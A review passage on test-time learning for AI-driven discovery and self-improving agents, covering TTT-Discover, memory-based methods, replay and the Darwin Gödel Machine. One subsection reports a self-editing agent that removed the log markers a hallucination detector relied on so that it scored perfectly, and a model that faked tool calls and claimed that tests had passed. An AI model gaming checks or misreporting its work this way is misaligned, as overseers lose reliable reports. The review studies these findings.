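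The system also chooses parents differently. It gives each stored solution s a priority of

Q(s) + c P(s) √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

Q(s) is the best reward the system has obtained starting from s, or the reward of s itself if the system has not used it yet. A solution that has led to one excellent result therefore keeps a high priority even if most edits to it failed. In the second term, P(s) is higher for solutions that rank higher in the archive, n(s) is the number of times the system has built on s, T is the total number of such uses across all solutions, and c sets the term's weight. This term raises the priority of rarely used solutions.

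### Results on single problems

One of the test problems is Erdős' minimum overlap problem. The goal is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two groups of equal size so that, when every number in the second group is subtracted from every number in the first, the most common difference occurs as few times as possible. With the numbers 1 to 4, the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} produce the difference −2 twice, but {1, 4} and {2, 3} produce each difference once. For large n, the score is the count of the most common difference divided by n.

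| Method | Minimum overlap (lower is better) | First autocorrelation (lower) | Second autocorrelation (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, best version | 0.380924 | 1.50317 | 0.9610 |
| Frozen gpt-oss-120b, 25,600 separate attempts | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
| TTT-Discover with gpt-oss-120b | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |

TTT-Discover set new records on the first two problems, and unlike ThetaEvolve, it did not start from AlphaEvolve's solution. On minimum overlap, however, the frozen model also beat AlphaEvolve just by making 25,600 attempts with no archive or training, so a new record alone is not evidence of learning.

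Yuksekgonul and colleagues also report better results than ThetaEvolve with a model of similar size. On the first autocorrelation inequality, TTT-Discover reached 1.50525 and ThetaEvolve 1.50681. But ThetaEvolve did not use reinforcement learning on that problem, so the comparison can't show which way of training is better. On the second inequality, where both used training, TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve scored almost the same (0.9472 and 0.9468).

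A test on another kind of problem separates the effects of the archive and the training more clearly. TriMul is a calculation used in predicting the structure of proteins, and the task is to write a program that performs it as fast as possible on a graphics chip. The best human program took 1,371 microseconds. Each row of the table shows the fastest program from one run:

| How the weights change | With stored solutions | Without stored solutions |
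|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2,061 | 5,352 |
| Training on average reward | 1,986 | 5,329 |
| Training that favours the best attempts | 1,203 | 5,274 |

Without stored solutions, neither kind of training made much difference. Storing solutions more than halved the running time even with frozen weights. Training that favoured the best attempts then cut it by a further 42%, while ordinary training cut it by only 4%. These are single runs on one problem, and better settings might have helped the weaker versions. But they fit the result of ThetaEvolve's static control, where reinforcement learning also needed stored solutions to work.

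### What remains after the problem is solved

A TTT-Discover run returns the best solution it found, and the next problem starts again from the original model, not the trained weights. The hundredth problem therefore takes about as much compute as the first. The restart is deliberate, because training can sacrifice the model's other abilities if that helps it find one exceptional answer.

The solutions can still be useful under conditions the system didn't train on. The system timed its TriMul programs only on H100 chips, but the best one was also faster than the best human program on three other types of chip. A method for removing noise from genetic data worked on two datasets that the system had not used in training. These results show that the solutions are robust, but that robustness doesn't make the model better at finding the next solution.

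The method also needs scores that reflect small improvements. If every failed attempt scored zero, as with a proof graded only as right or wrong, there would be no partial progress to store and build on. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call extending the method to such problems the most important next step.

### Guidance-TTT: training an adviser

Training a large model for every problem is expensive, and a good idea can receive a low score because of a mistake in the code. In *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), Jiang, Qu and colleagues introduce Guidance-TTT, which divides the work between two models. A small adviser reads a summary of a stored solution and suggests a change in plain language. A larger solver, GLM-5.2, then rewrites the full program to follow the suggestion. Guidance-TTT uses the score to update the adviser's weights and leaves the solver's unchanged. *PACEvolve++* (2026) had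 already trained an adviser to work with leading coding models.

Guidance-TTT beat the best results from earlier papers on all four of its test problems. On *polyomino packing*, in which a program fits irregular pieces together as densely as possible, it scored 91.89 out of 100, compared with 89.40 for the best earlier system and 89.10 for the best human solution. On TriMul, it led by only 2 microseconds (1,129 against 1,131).

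Most of its strength seems to come from the solver:

| Set-up, with an 8B model | Polyomino packing (higher is better) | TriMul in microseconds (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained adviser with GLM-5.2 | 91.89 | 1,226 |
| Untrained adviser with GLM-5.2 | 84.85 | 1,257 |
| Trained adviser that also sees a second stored solution | 82.12 | 1,167 |
| Trained 8B model that writes the programs itself | 41.63 | 9,665 |

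Jiang and colleagues conclude from the last row that it is much better to train the adviser than the model that writes the solution. But that row also replaces GLM-5.2 with a far weaker programmer. It is fairer to compare the trained adviser with the untrained one. Training added 7 points on polyomino packing and cut the running time on TriMul by about 2%. Including a summary of a second stored solution changed both results by more than training did, making one worse and the other better. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell how much of any of these differences is due to chance.

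Guidance-TTT scored 83.19 on polyomino packing for about $120, with gpt-oss-120b as the frozen solver. TTT-Discover trained the same large model directly and scored 83.72 for about $283. Part of the saving comes from making fewer attempts (3,840 instead of 25,600) rather than from training a smaller model.

Each run trains a new adviser for one problem. General advice such as "try a coarse search before refining" might carry over to other problems more easily than code does, but checking this would require a test like the one Wang and colleagues ran with their model trained on circle packing.

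### Learning from searches on hundreds of problems

In *Evolution Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran OpenEvolve on 371 optimisation tasks and recorded how each parent program changed. They then fine-tuned small models on about 30,000 of the changes that had improved a score, and tested them on 22 tasks not used in training.

The results were positive overall but uneven. On one set of 10 tasks, the 9B model improved by an average of 10%, but by only about 4% without circle packing, where its score rose from 1.17 to 1.94 (the human record is 2.634). On the Hadamard problem, the two largest models improved while the two smallest got worse, one of them by 62%. Average scores on six competitive programming tasks rose from 32 to 46 for the 9B model but hardly changed for the 8B model.

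Increasing the number of training tasks from 15 to 355 improved performance on held-out tasks by an average of 14%. This suggests that variety helps, although more tasks probably also meant more examples. The choice of examples matters too. Training the 8B model on all the recorded changes, instead of only the improvements, made it worse at three mathematical problems than it was before fine-tuning.

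However, these models did not learn from their own experience. A model with 397 billion parameters wrote all the recorded programs, so the gains may come from imitating a much stronger programmer. The training was also supervised, without reinforcement learning.

The study also includes a small test of whether earlier learning helps later learning. The researchers used a method based on TTT-Discover to train both the fine-tuned 8B model and the original model on single problems. On minimum overlap, the fine-tuned model reached 0.380948 and the original reached 0.380956. The models tied on two versions of circle packing. Earlier training on hundreds of tasks therefore made almost no difference to the final scores, although scores this close to the record leave little room for a difference. The fine-tuned model might still have reached its scores sooner, and comparing speed would be a better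 test of compounding.

### Replaying a model's own correct answers

In standard training for reasoning, a model learns from its own attempts at thousands of mathematics problems. A program checks the answers, and each attempt normally contributes to one weight update before the system discards it. *ExGRPO* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the correct answers and uses them again.

Their system works as follows:

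1. The model makes eight attempts at a problem. If some are correct, the system stores those and records the success rate.
2. If all eight are correct, the system retires the problem, since there is little left to learn from it.
3. Later, the system picks stored problems, favouring those that the model solves about half the time.
4. For each one, it chooses the correct answer in which the current model is most confident about each successive word.
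5. It puts that answer in a group with seven new attempts at the same problem and updates the weights with a version of GRPO. A correction accounts for the fact that an older version of the model wrote the stored answer.

Half of each training batch comes from the archive and half from new problems. The researchers then tested the model on separate benchmarks, where it answered without any archive:

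| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Six mathematics benchmarks | Three other reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.0% | 15.4% |
| RL without replay | 45.3% | 56.4% |
| RL with replay | 48.3% | 58.3% |

Across five models, replay added an average of 3.5 points in mathematics and 7.6 on the other benchmarks. Including a Llama model whose training collapsed without replay probably raised these averages. That model solved so few problems that it could learn little from new attempts, so a few early successes were worth keeping.

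This is better evidence of learning across problems than most of the results above, since the model trains on its own answers and the tests use new questions. But reinforcement learning without replay accounts for most of the improvement. In the table, it adds 26 points in mathematics, and replay adds 3 more. The gain from replay also depends on careful selection of problems. It shrank to about 1 point when the researchers favoured harder problems or changed how strongly they favoured those of medium difficulty.

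*Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) selects individual attempts instead, favouring those whose result was unusual for their group, such as the only correct answer among many wrong ones. It adds them to the full set of new attempts, and reports better results than ordinary GRPO and simpler replay at every model size tested.

Too much replay can make a model worse than no replay at all, as happened in ExGRPO when stored answers made up 75% of each batch. Stored solutions can also reach correct answers through bad reasoning, as some of the trajectories in Traj-Bootstrap did. Zhan and colleagues found that repeated training on such solutions taught models to insert useless blocks of code into their answers to mathematics problems, which they call a "snowball effect". They reduce this effect by favoring answers in which the model is more certain, because its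 certainty in a correct answer tends to be higher when the reasoning is sound.

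## Test-Time Memory Evolution: updating memory instead of weights

ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover store the programs they find, but what the model learns about improving them goes into its weights. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask whether the model could write those lessons down instead. Their method, Test-Time Memory Evolution (TTME), keeps both search systems but replaces training with a text memory that the model updates during the search. They hypothesize that current models already know enough mathematics and programming to use such lessons without further training.

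### Guidelines and strategies

The memory has two parts, and the model updates both after every second search step.

*Guideline Memory* holds practical advice for writing programs. The model reads a summary of recent successes and failures and proposes up to three guidelines, each with a trigger, a reason and an action. For example, some programs crashed because they passed a "dtype" setting to a random-number function that doesn't accept one, so a guideline tells the model to convert the numbers afterwards. When a new guideline closely matches an old one, the system keeps the old text and counts the repetition. It stores at most 24 guidelines, gives priority to those that recur most often, and drops any that have not recurred for 20 steps. Every prompt for a new program includes the current list.

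*Strategy Memory* holds ideas for raising the score, which the model extracts only from edits that improved on their parent program. On the second autocorrelation inequality, for example, a program may start with a coarse step function, make many small adjustments, split the steps into narrower ones (*up-sampling*), and adjust again. One improvement could travel through the memory like this:

1. Suppose an edited program adds a stage after the up-sampling that uses L-BFGS-B, a standard method that estimates the curvature of the score to choose better steps. It scores higher than its parent.
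2. The model compares the two programs and their scores, then writes a short note about the idea. The note must not name any function or variable, so that it also applies to programs with different code.
3. The model groups notes that share an idea into one entry. The paper's sample entry for this idea lists two ways to apply it. L-BFGS-B can run just before the final small adjustments, or before another round of up-sampling.
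4. Later, the search picks a different program as the parent. The model looks through the stored strategies, chooses this one, and writes an instruction for that particular program. The sample instruction is to add L-BFGS-B after the second up-sampling, run it for a few hundred steps, and finish with a brief round of small adjustments.
5. The model writes half of the new programs with this instruction and half without it. Those that beat their parent supply notes for the next update.

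If no stored strategy suits the parent, the model proposes a new idea.

Another sample note says that when f ∗ f reaches its maximum at several positions, the program should average the gradients from all of them instead of using just one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe a similar idea among the steps that led TTT-Discover to its record on the first autocorrelation inequality. TTT-Discover keeps the idea in the winning program and perhaps in the weights. TTME also records it in words, separately from the code, which makes it easier to apply to a different program.

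### Scores in three conditions

The researchers tested three versions of each search system, one with weight updates, one with text memory, and one with neither. All three keep the archive of programs, so even the version with neither builds on its earlier solutions. Within each system, the versions also made the same number of attempts at writing a program, 25,600 per run in TTT-Discover and 33,280 in ThetaEvolve.

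| System, model and problem | Better score | Weight updates | Neither | Text memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-Discover, Qwen3-8B, minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380932 | 0.380957 | 0.380927 |
| Same, first autocorrelation | Lower | 1.50525 | 1.505242 | 1.504329 |
| Same, second autocorrelation | Higher | 0.9472 | 0.944771 | 0.949248 |
| TTT-Discover, gpt-oss-120b, minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380876 | 0.380945 | 0.380862 |
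| Same, first autocorrelation | Lower | 1.50287 | 1.505966 | 1.502745 |
| Same, second autocorrelation | Higher | 0.9591 | 0.953682 | 0.960784 |
| ThetaEvolve, 8B model, second autocorrelation | Higher | 0.9469 | 0.947375 | 0.948148 |
| Same, third autocorrelation | Lower | 1.4930 | 1.519277 | 1.464224 |
| Same, Hadamard | Higher | 0.5764 | 0.571085 | 0.579938 |

Text memory has the best score in every row. With gpt-oss-120b, it beat the records that TTT-Discover had set on minimum overlap and the first autocorrelation inequality. Anyone can check these results by computing the function's score, so a frozen model with text memory can certainly reach these scores. It is harder to establish whether text memory works better than training.

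### What memory saves

Liu and colleagues measured costs for Qwen3-8B in TTT-Discover. One exaFLOP here is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.

| Problem | Hours, weight updates | Hours, text memory | ExaFLOPs, weight updates | ExaFLOPs, text memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation | 11.76 | 5.36 | 29.47 | 4.53 |
| Second autocorrelation | 12.73 | 6.66 | 33.09 | 5.69 |
| Minimum overlap | 11.67 | 4.85 | 26.21 | 4.15 |

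Text memory cut computation by 82.8% to 84.6% and running time by 47.7% to 58.4%. These figures include the extra model calls that maintain and search the memory. The saving is large even though TTT-Discover trains only a small set of added weights.

The running times leave out the time spent testing the programs, each of which may run for up to 1,000 seconds. If testing added ten hours to each version on the first autocorrelation inequality, memory would save 29% of the total time instead of 54.5%. The researchers don't report a comparison of running times for gpt-oss-120b or ThetaEvolve.

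### Old scores against new runs

The scores for weight updates come from the original papers, while Liu and colleagues ran the other two versions themselves. Any difference between their set-up and the original ones could therefore look like an advantage for memory.

ThetaEvolve's results on the second autocorrelation inequality show why this matters. The new run with neither method scored 0.947375, above the trained model's 0.9469. In the original experiments by Wang and colleagues, the best of three untrained runs scored 0.9433 after the same 65 steps. One of those runs used the same *random seed* (the number that starts a program's random choices) as the new run, so the higher score must come from a change in the set-up or from randomness that the seed doesn't control. The rise of 0.0041 is more than three times memory's lead over the trained model. If a new trained run rose by as much,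 it would score about 0.951 and beat the version with memory.

The trained and untrained runs with Qwen3-8B also tied on the first autocorrelation inequality, so beating weight updates there means little more than beating the plain search.

The difference in the number of runs partly strengthens the case for memory. ThetaEvolve's trained scores are the best of three runs, and memory beat them with only one run per problem. The average trained run did worse than the best one on all three problems. Memory's lead is most convincing on the third autocorrelation inequality, where its score of 1.4642 is well below those of both the best trained run and the new run with neither method.

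For TTT-Discover, the study reports one score per condition and no measure of how much runs vary. On minimum overlap with gpt-oss-120b, where lower scores are better, memory leads by 0.000014. The new frozen run scored 0.380945 with an archive, while Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reached 0.380906 with the same frozen model and no archive. The archive was expected to help, but the run with it scored worse, by almost three times memory's lead.

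Tiny gains can also come from refining a solution. For minimum overlap, the function found using memory has 801 steps and TTT-Discover's has 600, and narrower steps may allow a slightly better score. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) reports that on mathematical problems, tuning the numerical settings of one intermediate program often matches or beats the search's final result. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) finds that simple and complex methods do about equally well on mathematical bounds when they search the same space.

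Winning all nine comparisons is still better evidence than any single margin. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, this would happen once in 512 times, but the nine overlap in problems and models, so they aren't fully independent. Luck is still an unlikely explanation for memory's wins over the version with neither memory nor weight updates, which Liu and colleagues ran in the same set-up. Its wins over weight updates could come from a consistent difference between the old and new set-ups.

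A fairer comparison may already be possible. The study reports running times and the share of working programs for Qwen3-8B with weight updates, so the researchers apparently trained that model themselves, but their tables use the original paper's scores for it. They have released their code, and no reply or independent replication appears to have been published as of early October 2026.

### Which part of the memory helps

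To see what each part contributes, Liu and colleagues removed one at a time, using gpt-oss-120b in TTT-Discover:

| Memory in use | First autocorrelation (lower is better) | Second autocorrelation (higher) | Minimum overlap (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.502745 | 0.960784 | 0.380862 |
| Strategies only | 1.505644 | 0.958506 | 0.380865 |
| Guidelines only | 1.505981 | 0.956493 | 0.380864 |
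| Neither | 1.505966 | 0.953682 | 0.380946 |

They conclude that both parts are worth keeping, but the results differ between problems. On minimum overlap, either part alone gives almost the whole gain. On the first autocorrelation inequality, neither part helps much alone, and nearly all the gain appears when both are present. The two parts might depend on each other for that problem, or the full version might have had one lucky run.

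Extra computation could also explain the gain over the plain search. Besides the 512 attempts in each ThetaEvolve step, the system makes about 64 model calls to choose a strategy and write an instruction for each parent, plus the calls that update the memory. But when Wang and colleagues extended their untrained runs from 65 to 100 steps, the average scores improved by only 0.0007 on the second and third autocorrelation inequalities and 0.0015 on the Hadamard problem. Memory's lead over the plain search is 0.055 on the third inequality and 0.009 on the Hadamard problem, so more attempts alone probably can't explain those leads. On the second inequality, the lead is only 0.0008, about the same as the gain from the longer runs.

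The researchers also combined memory with weight updates, using Qwen3-8B. The combination scored 0.944141 on the second autocorrelation inequality and 0.380944 on minimum overlap, worse than either method alone. They take this as support for replacing training with memory. However, the model being trained also wrote the notes and chose the strategies. Its reward depended only on the programs, so training may have made it worse at those other tasks. Having a frozen copy of the model manage the memory would test this.

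### The next problem

Each TTME run starts with both memories empty, just as each TTT-Discover run starts from the original weights. The study therefore compares two ways of making progress on a single problem, and does not test which would help more on the next problem.

Updating weights or keeping notes could each help an agent on later tasks. Wang and colleagues trained a model on circle packing and found that some of what its weights had learned transferred to other problems. Notes have the advantage that a different model can read them. A guideline about a random-number function could be useful in almost any numerical program, while advice about the maximum of f ∗ f applies to few problems. Kim and colleagues likewise found that general working habits transferred better between kinds of programming than detailed records did.

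*EvoMem* (Volkov, Khrulkov et al., 2026) tests a similar search system that reuses ideas from earlier problems. After each run, a frozen Gemini 3 Flash extracts ideas from the edits that improved a program. In later runs on other problems, the system adds at most three relevant ideas to the prompt for each edit. The archive of ideas never includes any from the problem under test.

Runs with memory had final scores that were 6.4% higher on average across nine groups of tasks. These runs also reached the baseline's best score after testing about a sixth as many programs. But results varied widely. When writing programs for graphics chips, one run with memory had to test about 20 times as many as its baseline.

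The researchers ran a more careful test on packing 32 circles, with five runs of each version:

| What the prompt adds | Average score | Worst run | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.8151 | 2.7388 | 2.9061 |
| Randomly chosen ideas from the archive | 2.8219 | 2.7538 | 2.8900 |
| Generic advice | 2.8805 | 2.7877 | 2.9228 |
| Relevant ideas from the archive | 2.9338 | 2.9278 | 2.9370 |

Generic advice, which uses no stored experience, gave more than half of the average gain. Still, the worst run with relevant ideas beat the best run with generic advice. Liu and colleagues did not include a generic-advice control, so some of TTME's benefit might also come from giving the model varied instructions, whatever their source.

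It is less clear how well those ideas transferred between dissimilar tasks. The problems that supplied the archive included packing 26 circles, which is nearly the same task as packing 32. Other ideas came from less similar problems. For example, when packing circles, the system reused an idea for spreading points apart. An automated check found that the model had put only about 4% of the retrieved ideas into the new programs, compared with 0.25% when the system chose ideas at random.

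Neither EvoMem, which uses notes, nor Wang and colleagues' transfer test, which uses weight updates, includes the other method for comparison. An experimenter could compare them by running both methods on circle packing with the same model, then giving one copy of the model the notes and another the trained weights. Both copies would then work on the Hadamard problem with equal compute, alongside an unchanged copy and one given generic advice.

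## The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents: agents that rewrite their own code

An agent's program is text, so a language model that can repair other software can also edit the program that runs it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes an archive of complete coding agents. Each new agent is an edited copy of an older one.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for a practical agent, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead. Like Darwinian evolution, it maintains many variants at once.

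### How an agent produces the next one

An agent here is a frozen language model plus a folder of Python code that supplies its tools, prompts and working routine. The first agent has two tools. One runs commands, and the other views, creates and overwrites files. Each cycle then adds a new agent:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few working children.
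2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed, including the hidden tests. It proposes one general improvement and words it as a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the resulting child on 10 coding tasks, then on more if the child does well enough.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

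If an agent solves a share α of its tasks and has n working children, its weight in the first step is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent that solves 50% and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children gets about 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to become the next parent. Go-Explore, which inspired this rule, favoured rarely visited game states in a similar way.

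The language model stays the same throughout. Zhang, Hu and colleagues imagine agents that rewrite their own training scripts and produce a new model, but leave this to future work because training costs so much. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) formally makes the same distinction, treating the agents' code and the archive as what changes and the model's answers as an outside resource. The agents also can't change the rule for choosing parents or o1's instructions.

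### An edit that helped

The first agent's editing tool could only overwrite whole files. To correct one line in a 900-line file, the model had to write out all 900 lines again, and any mistake could break something else.

Agent 24 in the SWE-bench run has a better editing tool. The model supplies a piece of the existing text and its replacement, and the tool makes the substitution. If the old text doesn't appear exactly once in the file, the tool returns an error and leaves the file as it was. Many later agents descend from agent 24, and the best agent of the run has the same change in its history.

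Another edit in that history adds a check on the agent's finished work. If the agent has changed nothing, or only test files, it starts again, up to three attempts. Other edits have the agent make several attempts and a language model choose the best.

A coding agent uses the same tools on itself as on its tasks, so a better editing tool can also make it easier for the agent to edit itself next time. This is the main reason to think the agent's gains might build on one another. The reasoning assumes, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge, that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at modifying itself.

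### Scores and cost

The researchers ran 80 cycles on the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified and another 80 on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for all self-edits and for the SWE-bench tasks, and o3-mini for the Polyglot tasks.

| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, selected tasks | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
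| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The best Polyglot agent scored 7 points lower on the full benchmark than on the 50 tasks. Some of this drop is expected, because the search chose the agent for its score on those 50. Most of the full benchmark was new to the agent, so the rise from 14.2% to 30.7% is a better estimate of its improvement on unseen exercises. The SWE-bench score has no such check on unseen tasks, because the search used the same tasks to pick promising agents.

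OpenHands, a human-designed open-source agent, scored 51.0% on 200 of these SWE-bench tasks with the same Claude model. So the search started from a deliberately simple agent and produced one about as good as people had already built. The search took two weeks and cost about $22,000.

Three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the method doesn't depend on one lucky run there.

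### What the archive and the self-editing each add

The researchers compared the full system with three weaker versions:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Only the latest working agent survives | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

In the version where the first agent makes every edit, edits still accumulate in the archive, but the editor never improves. That version gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system, so most of the improvement didn't require a better editor. Letting the agents edit themselves added about 10 points on each benchmark.

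Removing the archive hurt performance far more, but that version also always continued from the latest agent, even after a bad edit, so one mistake could hold back everything that followed. A version that always edited the best agent scored 8 to 10 points below the full system, which is a fairer estimate of the benefit of sometimes building on weaker agents. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents.

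The versions in these comparisons ran for the same number of cycles, but their budgets differed. A run without self-editing, or without the archive, cost about $10,000 on SWE-bench, less than half as much as the full system. Better agents also tend to use more computation per task, partly because they make several attempts. A version with the original tools and more attempts per task might have closed some of the gap.

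The share of new agents that could still edit code is more direct evidence that the editors improved. In the full system, 41 of 80 new agents (51.3%) could do so, compared with 26 of 80 (32.5%) when the first agent made every edit. This comparison with a fixed editor is still weaker evidence than the swap test described in the first section.

### Other models, benchmarks and languages

The researchers then gave the evolved programs to models that had played no part in the search, and tried each program on the other benchmark:

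| Where the agent evolved | Where it was tested | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

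The program that evolved on SWE-bench transferred well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor with the first agent's crude tools, but with the evolved program it beat the predecessor by 9.5 points. A poor program can evidently hide much of what a model can do.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also cite the Polyglot results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but gains of little more than a point hardly support this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already solved 32.0% of Polyglot with the first agent's program, more than o3-mini solved after the whole search. The edits may mostly have fixed problems that o3-mini had with the original program and Claude didn't.

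Transfer between programming languages worked better. The agent from a run that used only Python exercises clearly beat the first agent in the other languages. It also beat Aider, a coding agent that people had developed against this benchmark for over a year.

### A perfect score without a solution

A self-editing agent can also raise its score by interfering with the measurement. The researchers saw this when they used the system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. During long tasks, the model sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its result, then reported that all tests had passed when it had not run anything.

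To detect this, the researchers had the agent's program put special markers around every real tool call in its log. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a call. Agents could score up to 2 points for using real tools and not imitating calls.

One agent scored 1.67 with honest methods, such as deleting invented tool results from the text. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two edits in its line of descent. It had disobeyed its instructions by removing the log markers that the detector searched for, so the detector would find nothing even if the model kept inventing results.

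The researchers hid the detector's code from the agents during self-editing and report that this kind of gaming was more common when the code was visible. In the main SWE-bench experiment, o1 had access to the hidden tests when it proposed improvements, which could have led to stored answers. The researchers inspected the logs and edits by hand and found none. The gains with other models and on other benchmarks also make stored answers an unlikely explanation.

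### Rival and later systems

The evidence that self-editing agents need a broad archive is less clear outside this study. The version that always edits the best agent copies the approach of the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), a system from the same period. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), SICA's developers reported that its score rose from 17% to 53% on their own random subset of SWE-bench Verified. The tasks differ, so this doesn't contradict the 39.7% in the table above, but it shows that a greedier search can also make large gains.

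Ren and colleagues explain that the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agents become parents using a measure based on *clades*, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score but excellent descendants is then a better parent than its own score suggests, so the method doesn't have to assume that the best coder is also the best at editing its own code.

The scores of these systems don't show which search method works best. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* lists one later system at 56.7% on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks and another at 78.3%, but the systems use different language models. To compare search methods, researchers would have to test each with the same model, tasks and budget.

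### Hyperagents: changing how the agent improves

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests agents on coding because editing their own code is also a coding task. An agent that became better at writing poetry wouldn't necessarily become better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove this dependence on coding, as well as the fixed step that uses o1 to choose what the agent should improve.

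A *hyperagent* is a single program with two parts. The *task agent* does the work, such as reviewing a paper. The *meta agent* reads earlier results and edits the program, including its own code. Its starting instruction is only to modify any part of the code, and its starting tools already include text replacement like agent 24's. The system still keeps an archive of agents, and the language model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents stay fixed.

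Over a run, the meta agents improved their own working methods. One wrote code to record scores across generations and calculate whether they were rising. Another kept written notes about which changes had worked. In the paper-reviewing task, it noted that generation 55 was the most accurate but too harsh, that generation 64 was more balanced, and that generation 66 accepted 94% of papers because the previous correction had gone too far. It then planned to combine the strengths of generations 55 and 64. These notes resemble the lessons that ReasoningBank stores, but they concern how to improve an agent instead of how to do a task.

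### Results in coding, reviewing and robotics

On Polyglot, hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, improving from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. The researchers also ran them for 100 cycles on two other kinds of work at once. In paper reviewing, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a paper. In robotics, it writes the reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised writing rewards for walking, and in the final test they had to write one that makes the robot raise its body as high as possible.

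The table gives the median test score of five runs:

| Version | Paper reviewing | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with the original meta agent throughout | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with instructions rewritten for these domains | 0.590 | 0.348 |
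| Existing human design | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The zeros in paper reviewing are misleading. The researchers point out that the first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. One agent that accepted 99% of papers scored 0.49, so learning to write "accept" in the right place could account for most of the rise from zero to 0.710. The robot test is better evidence of quality. The existing reward function makes the robot stand as tall as it can, while hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that taught it to jump.

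Hyperagents clearly beat the versions with a fixed meta agent or no archive. They also scored higher than the Darwin Gödel Machine with instructions that people had rewritten for each domain, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Hyperagents therefore roughly matched the hand-adapted system without needing the adaptation.

### Measuring the ability to improve

To test the meta agent separately, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues define *improvement@k*. A fixed meta agent M starts from a task agent A and produces up to k new versions, A′. Its score is the gain of the best version over the starting one:

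imp@k = max score(A′) − score(A)

The experiments used k = 50, and the version that did best on validation tasks was then scored on the test. The new domain, which none of the agents had seen in the earlier runs, was grading solutions to Mathematical Olympiad problems.

From each of five earlier runs on reviewing and robotics, the researchers picked one hyperagent to transfer. They wanted one whose descendants had improved quickly, so they ranked each agent i by

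G(i) = average over descendants j of (αⱼ − αᵢ) × 0.6^d

where α is an agent's score and d is the number of generations between i and j. If an agent scoring 0.40 has a child at 0.50, a grandchild at 0.60 and another child at 0.40, its rank score is (0.06 + 0.072 + 0) / 3 = 0.044. Like the Huxley-Gödel Machine's measure, this judges agents by their descendants.

They then transferred the whole hyperagent, or only one of its parts:

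| What came from the earlier runs | Gain in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

Agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine with rewritten instructions gained nothing when the researchers transferred them in the same way.

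Comparing "nothing" with "meta agent only" is very close to a swap test. Both meta agents start from the same task agent, get the same number of cycles, and work in a domain that neither has practised in. The later one wins in all five runs. This is the most direct evidence so far that an agent's earlier work can make it better at improving.

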